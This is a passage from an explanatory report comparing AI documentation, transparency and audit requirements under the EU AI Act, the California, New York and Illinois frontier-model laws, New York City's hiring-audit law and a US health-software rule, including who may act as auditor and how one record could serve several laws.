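| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of the models | Technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, and a summary of training content | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Duties 2 August 2025, fines 2 August 2026 |
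| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework and transparency reports | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Much the same documents | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
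| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same developers | The same documents and an annual audit report | An independent auditor, then the state attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Summary of a bias audit | An independent auditor, then a city department | $500, then $1,500 for later violations | Enforced since July 2023 |
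| US health-software rule | Developers of certified health-record software | 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply | Certification bodies and the federal health department | Loss of certification | 1 January 2025 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The technical documentation for a high-risk system is much longer than a model card. Annex IV of the AI Act requires the system's intended purpose and version, its design, its training data, its test reports, the foreseeable risks and the arrangements for human oversight. The provider must give the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to be used on, which amounts to a disaggregated evaluation. The provider keeps this file for ten years and shows it to the authorities. Customers get the shorter instructions for use, which cover the purpose, the tested accuracy and known circumstances in which the system could cause harm.

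None of this is compulsory yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that the technical standards and the national bodies meant to assess these systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without a standard, a vendor would have to guess how much testing is enough to comply.

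The regulation also exempts many existing systems. If a vendor puts its hiring model on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once the vendor significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor could therefore have a lawful reason to launch before December 2027 and postpone major design changes. An auditor who finds no technical documentation in 2029 should check the launch date before reporting non-compliance.

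The amended Article 11, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps", the next size up, to use a simplified documentation form. The Commission has to design the form, and notified bodies have to accept it. The form could save a firm with ten employees substantial time, but its value to an auditor will depend on whether it still requires results by group.

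Another amendment helps customers who change a system's purpose and so take over the provider's duties, such as a retailer that adapts a general chatbot to screen job applicants. The original provider must then give the customer sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception gives vendors another reason, besides those described earlier, to add a disclaimer to the card that narrows the intended use.

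Most providers of stand-alone systems will check their own compliance. The Digital Omnibus lists the types of system for which a country can appoint notified bodies, and the only stand-alone ones are biometric systems for remote identification, categorisation of people and emotion recognition. Hiring and credit-scoring software are not on the list, so the vendor of the hiring model will assess its own compliance, sign a declaration and keep the file in case an authority asks for it.

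National market surveillance authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, although Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only where a country has set up its authority. The AI Office supervises some systems directly, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, it has powers that an outside auditor working under contract lacks: it can enter offices, copy records, question staff, order access to the system and appoint independent auditors. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

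### General-purpose models in the EU

The postponement did not affect general-purpose models. Since August 2025, their providers have had to prepare three documents: technical documentation for the AI Office on request, information for businesses that build products on the model, and a public summary of the content used for training. Providers of free, open-source models can skip the first two unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

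The Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance that the Commission published in July 2025, combines the first two documents in a Model Documentation Form. The form covers:

- the model's name, version, release date and size
- its inputs, outputs and architecture
- how the provider distributes and licenses it
- acceptable and intended uses
- the training process, and the main design choices
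- the type, source and preparation of the data
- computing power and energy use.

Each item on the form is marked with the readers entitled to it, so the provider fills in one form and sends different parts to different people. A company that signs the Code also agrees to update the form and keep old versions for ten years. If a hospital has built a chatbot on the model, its auditor can get the part meant for businesses that build on the model through the hospital. That part helps the auditor confirm the version and permitted uses, but it is much less useful for judging quality, because the form covers how the provider built the model and very little about how well it performs. Safety results for the most capable models go into the separate Model Report.

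### California and New York

American states have focused on the few companies that train the largest models. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law's main requirements are that developers publish a framework, explain how they define and assess catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents.

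SB 53 applies to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. These developers must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving its intended uses and any restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report. The complaint about the tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards is based on the duty to follow the framework.

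A computing threshold is easy to check but only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. A developer that reaches the same capability with a tenth of the computing power would fall outside the law. The EU sets its threshold lower, at 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add models below it that it considers risky.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences minor but meaningful. For example, developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours in New York and, in most cases, within 15 days in California.

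*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how New York and California each considered requiring outside checks and then dropped the idea. New York's bill originally included the requirement, which met fierce opposition and was removed before signing. California's legislature added one in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Developers in both states must disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

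Supporters and critics disagree about who should decide what counts as adequate safety work. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the state laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safeguards and the government checks their claims. The report calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices still to be made.

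Critics reply that a company can comply with very little effort. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that a company could publish a framework stating that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. If a commitment became inconvenient, the company could publish a new framework without it. The weak audit criterion discussed earlier has the same problem.

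The criticism is right about the text, but it may underestimate how much the risk of embarrassment deters companies. A company that admitted in its framework to doing nothing would attract scrutiny from journalists, customers and legislators. Vague wording is a more likely evasion, because a company that promises "appropriate" testing is hard to embarrass or catch in a breach.

### The annual audit in Illinois

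Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a rule that California and New York had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require this. It otherwise closely follows California's and New York's laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

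The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* settles what the auditor does.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when developers must begin publishing transparency reports. The duty to have a framework starts on 1 January 2028. The duty to hire an auditor starts on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first audit report could be published well into 2028 or later.

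The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the Act. That section covers the framework, the transparency reports, and the summaries of risk from internal use that the developer sends to the state's emergency management agency, normally every three months. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them.

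Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking.

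In the report, the auditor describes any material deviation from section 10, the reason for it, and how the developer could improve. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, explains the audit's methods, names the people who worked on the audit, and lists their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

*Publication.* Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. It must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

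Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) accurately describes the change as a move from documents that companies write about themselves to independent verification, but the verification is quite narrow. The auditor checks whether the developer carried out the review described in its own framework, and does not have to decide whether the model was safe. Suppose the framework requires a safety committee to review every model before release. The auditor can compare the date of the committee's decision with the release date, and a review held two days after release would be a deviation. If the framework commits the company only to "consider appropriate review", almost any record would satisfy it.

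Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Since the audit covers the whole section, this clause could widen the auditor's task to include testing claims in system cards. For example, if a developer wrote that it constantly monitored its models during testing, the auditor could ask for the logs. The scope of such checks depends largely on how auditors read the clause and whether "materials" includes the model itself. The Act does not expressly give the auditor the right to run tests on a model or interview staff.

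The provisions on redaction are also unclear. Regulators can ask for the audit report "with redactions", which suggests that the company may withhold the full text from them. But another section exempts unredacted reports held by regulators from freedom-of-information requests, which implies that regulators will sometimes have the full text. This matters because redactions can remove most of the evidence that persuaded the evaluators, as METR's work at Anthropic showed.

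The Illinois report covers part of the audit card that Staufer and colleagues proposed, namely the auditors' identity, methods and conflicts of interest, and the kinds of information they reviewed. It does not have to state how the developer chose the auditor, what it paid, how long the work took or which requests for access the developer refused. Most of the reports that Staufer and colleagues studied still disclosed much less than this.

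The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million for the larger company. Only the attorney general can sue. The published report may be a stronger incentive than the fine, because customers and investors will be able to read about any deviation the auditor found.

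CSIS notes that a Michigan bill would also require audits but is not close to final approval. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that three major proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator for the most advanced models, but that none has become law.

### New York City's experience with audit summaries

New York City has required audits for much longer, with poor results. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to hire or promote people only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the previous year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

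The summary has a fixed format. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, the auditor calculates a selection rate, which is the share of applicants the tool selects. Dividing it by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the earlier hiring example, the impact ratio for women was 0.70. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can post that ratio and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination claim.

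In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit summaries from only 18, or 4.6%, and notices to candidates from 13. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The retailer in the hiring example could argue that its recruiters make the real decisions. The study's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the 373 cases where investigators found no summary, since an outsider can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is breaking it.

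The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department responsible. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. Operators on the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

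Relying on complaints was a weak approach because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them. Employers also had a weak incentive to comply, since posting a bad ratio could invite a lawsuit, while a first violation costs at most $500. Fines can accumulate daily, but only if someone notices the violation.

The format was probably not the problem, since a reader can recalculate an impact ratio from the figures in the summary and compare it with another employer's. But a standard format can't help if employers decide whether to use it and nobody checks. Illinois's law partly avoids this difficulty because it covers few companies and, from January 2027, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state. The state will publish a list of those that file, so anyone can check whether a listed company has posted its audit report.

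### Model cards for health software

The closest thing to a compulsory model card in the United States is a federal rule on health-record software. The health department's technology office issued it in December 2023, and since 1 January 2025 developers who want federal certification have had to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool that comes with their software. The attributes include:

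- the tool's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- uses that the developer cautions against
- the data used to develop it, and how well that data represents the intended patients
- measures of accuracy and fairness
- who tested it outside the developer's own data, and with what results
- how often the developer will update and retest it.

Most of these would fit in the nine fields of the original model card. For a sepsis model like Epic's, the entry on outside testing would be especially useful, because a hospital could check before switching the model on whether anyone had tested it elsewhere. The developer can leave some entries blank if the information doesn't exist, and the buyer can treat those blanks as a warning.

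In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the requirement as part of a deregulation package called HTI-5. It argues mainly that developers spend time preparing and updating the information, and that lighter rules would leave more room for new AI products. Developers can also argue that a busy nurse will never open a list of 31 facts about an alert.

The case for keeping the rule is that the list mainly serves a hospital's clinical informatics team, not the nurse. The team can read it once, before deciding whether to install the tool and where to set the threshold. Without a rule, the team would have to negotiate with each vendor for the same facts, and a small hospital has little bargaining power. If few hospitals use the information now, the office could reasonably shorten the list and keep the entries on outside testing, patients and uses the developer warns against. Removing all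 31 entries would save developers some writing but leave each hospital to investigate more itself.

### Who may act as auditor

The laws also differ in how they choose the people who check the documents.

| Auditor | Qualification | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| EU notified body | A national authority appoints it for particular types of system after checking its competence | It can't advise the provider or have a stake in the system, but the provider pays its fees |
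| Certification body under ISO/IEC 42006 | It meets the general standard for certification bodies and has staff competent in AI | It must manage threats to its impartiality and can't certify a company it has advised |
| Auditor under Illinois's SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of the largest models | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and the fee doesn't depend on the result |
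| Auditor under New York City's Local Law 144 | None beyond being able to exercise objective and impartial judgement | It had no part in making, selling or using the tool, and has no job with or financial interest in the employer or vendor |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. This makes their certificates more trustworthy, but a certificate covers the company's management system, not its models. A certified vendor can still sell a sepsis model that misses a quarter of the cases in one group of patients, so a hospital still needs test results for the model itself.

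Illinois names no such standard. Its auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are well established for company accounts but much less so for AI safety. The state will not license auditors either, so each developer decides whether its candidate is competent. The Center for American Entrepreneurship objects in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) that the infrastructure to carry out such audits credibly does not yet exist in Illinois or elsewhere.

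This objection is partly right, but the legislature allowed for it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. The law also covers so few companies that it requires only a small number of audits a year. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are gaining relevant experience, though they may be too close to the companies. For example, OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, and the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so someone will have to decide whether such help counts.

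In the EU, by contrast, notified bodies face a demanding appointment process, and the shortage of them was one reason for the postponement. The Digital Omnibus lets a body apply once to be appointed under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices, and reuse certificates it already holds. This should speed up appointments, but the authorities still have to check that a body is competent to test AI, because experience with heart monitors doesn't qualify someone to test a sepsis model.

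### Can one document serve several laws?

A developer that sells in Chicago, New York and Paris would prefer to write one document for all three. How much of that document it can use in every city depends on which fields their laws all require.

| Field | EU high-risk file | EU Model Documentation Form | State transparency reports | US health-software rule | Local Law 144 summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
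| Intended use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restrictions or cautions on use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Results by group | Yes | No | No | Yes, as fairness measures | Yes |
| Risk assessment | Yes | No, but the Model Report covers it for some models | Yes, for large developers | A summary of how the developer manages risk | No |
| Main reader | Authorities | AI Office and businesses that build on the model | The public | Users of the software | The public |

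A developer that prepares its system card or model card to the Illinois standard would probably satisfy the California and New York laws too. Illinois requires seven basic facts in every transparency report: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and the restrictions. California requires the same seven. A developer that publishes these facts in its card complies with that part of the Illinois law and needs no separate report. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, which Illinois calls for in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Large companies may follow the Illinois standard everywhere, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in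 practice.

The Illinois Act also lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has approved as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits and incident reports at least as strict as the state's, and no such law exists yet.

Combining the state and EU documents is harder. CSIS found four elements in nearly every law it compared: a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment, and measures to reduce the risks. But the laws cover different risks. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU also counts harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, so the EU assessment could cover a model that manipulated voters without injuring anyone, while the Illinois one might not. A developer can write the EU assessment and take the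 Illinois summary from it, but an assessment written for Illinois would omit some risks the EU covers.

A document for one kind of product is of little use for another. The vendor of the hiring model could reuse its New York City impact ratios in its EU file as evidence of how the model affects different groups, but it would still have to document the error rates, training data, human oversight and everything else Annex IV requires. The ratios don't show whether the model chooses good employees, because a tool that selected applicants at random would also have ratios close to 1.

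The EU has begun to reduce repetition between its laws. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and data-protection law may already have required them to assess privacy risks. The Digital Omnibus lets them refer to the relevant parts of the privacy assessment instead of repeating them, and the AI Office will supply a questionnaire with space for these references.

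A developer with several products and markets can most practically keep one structured record and use software to produce a separate document for each law. Each fact, such as the version, the intended use or the miss rate for group B, would have a single entry. The Model Documentation Form already works roughly this way, with different readers receiving different parts. An auditor could check each fact once in the record and trace it to every document that repeats it. A mistake in the record would also appear in all of those documents, so the developer would need to log corrections and send them to everyone who had received the incorrect information.
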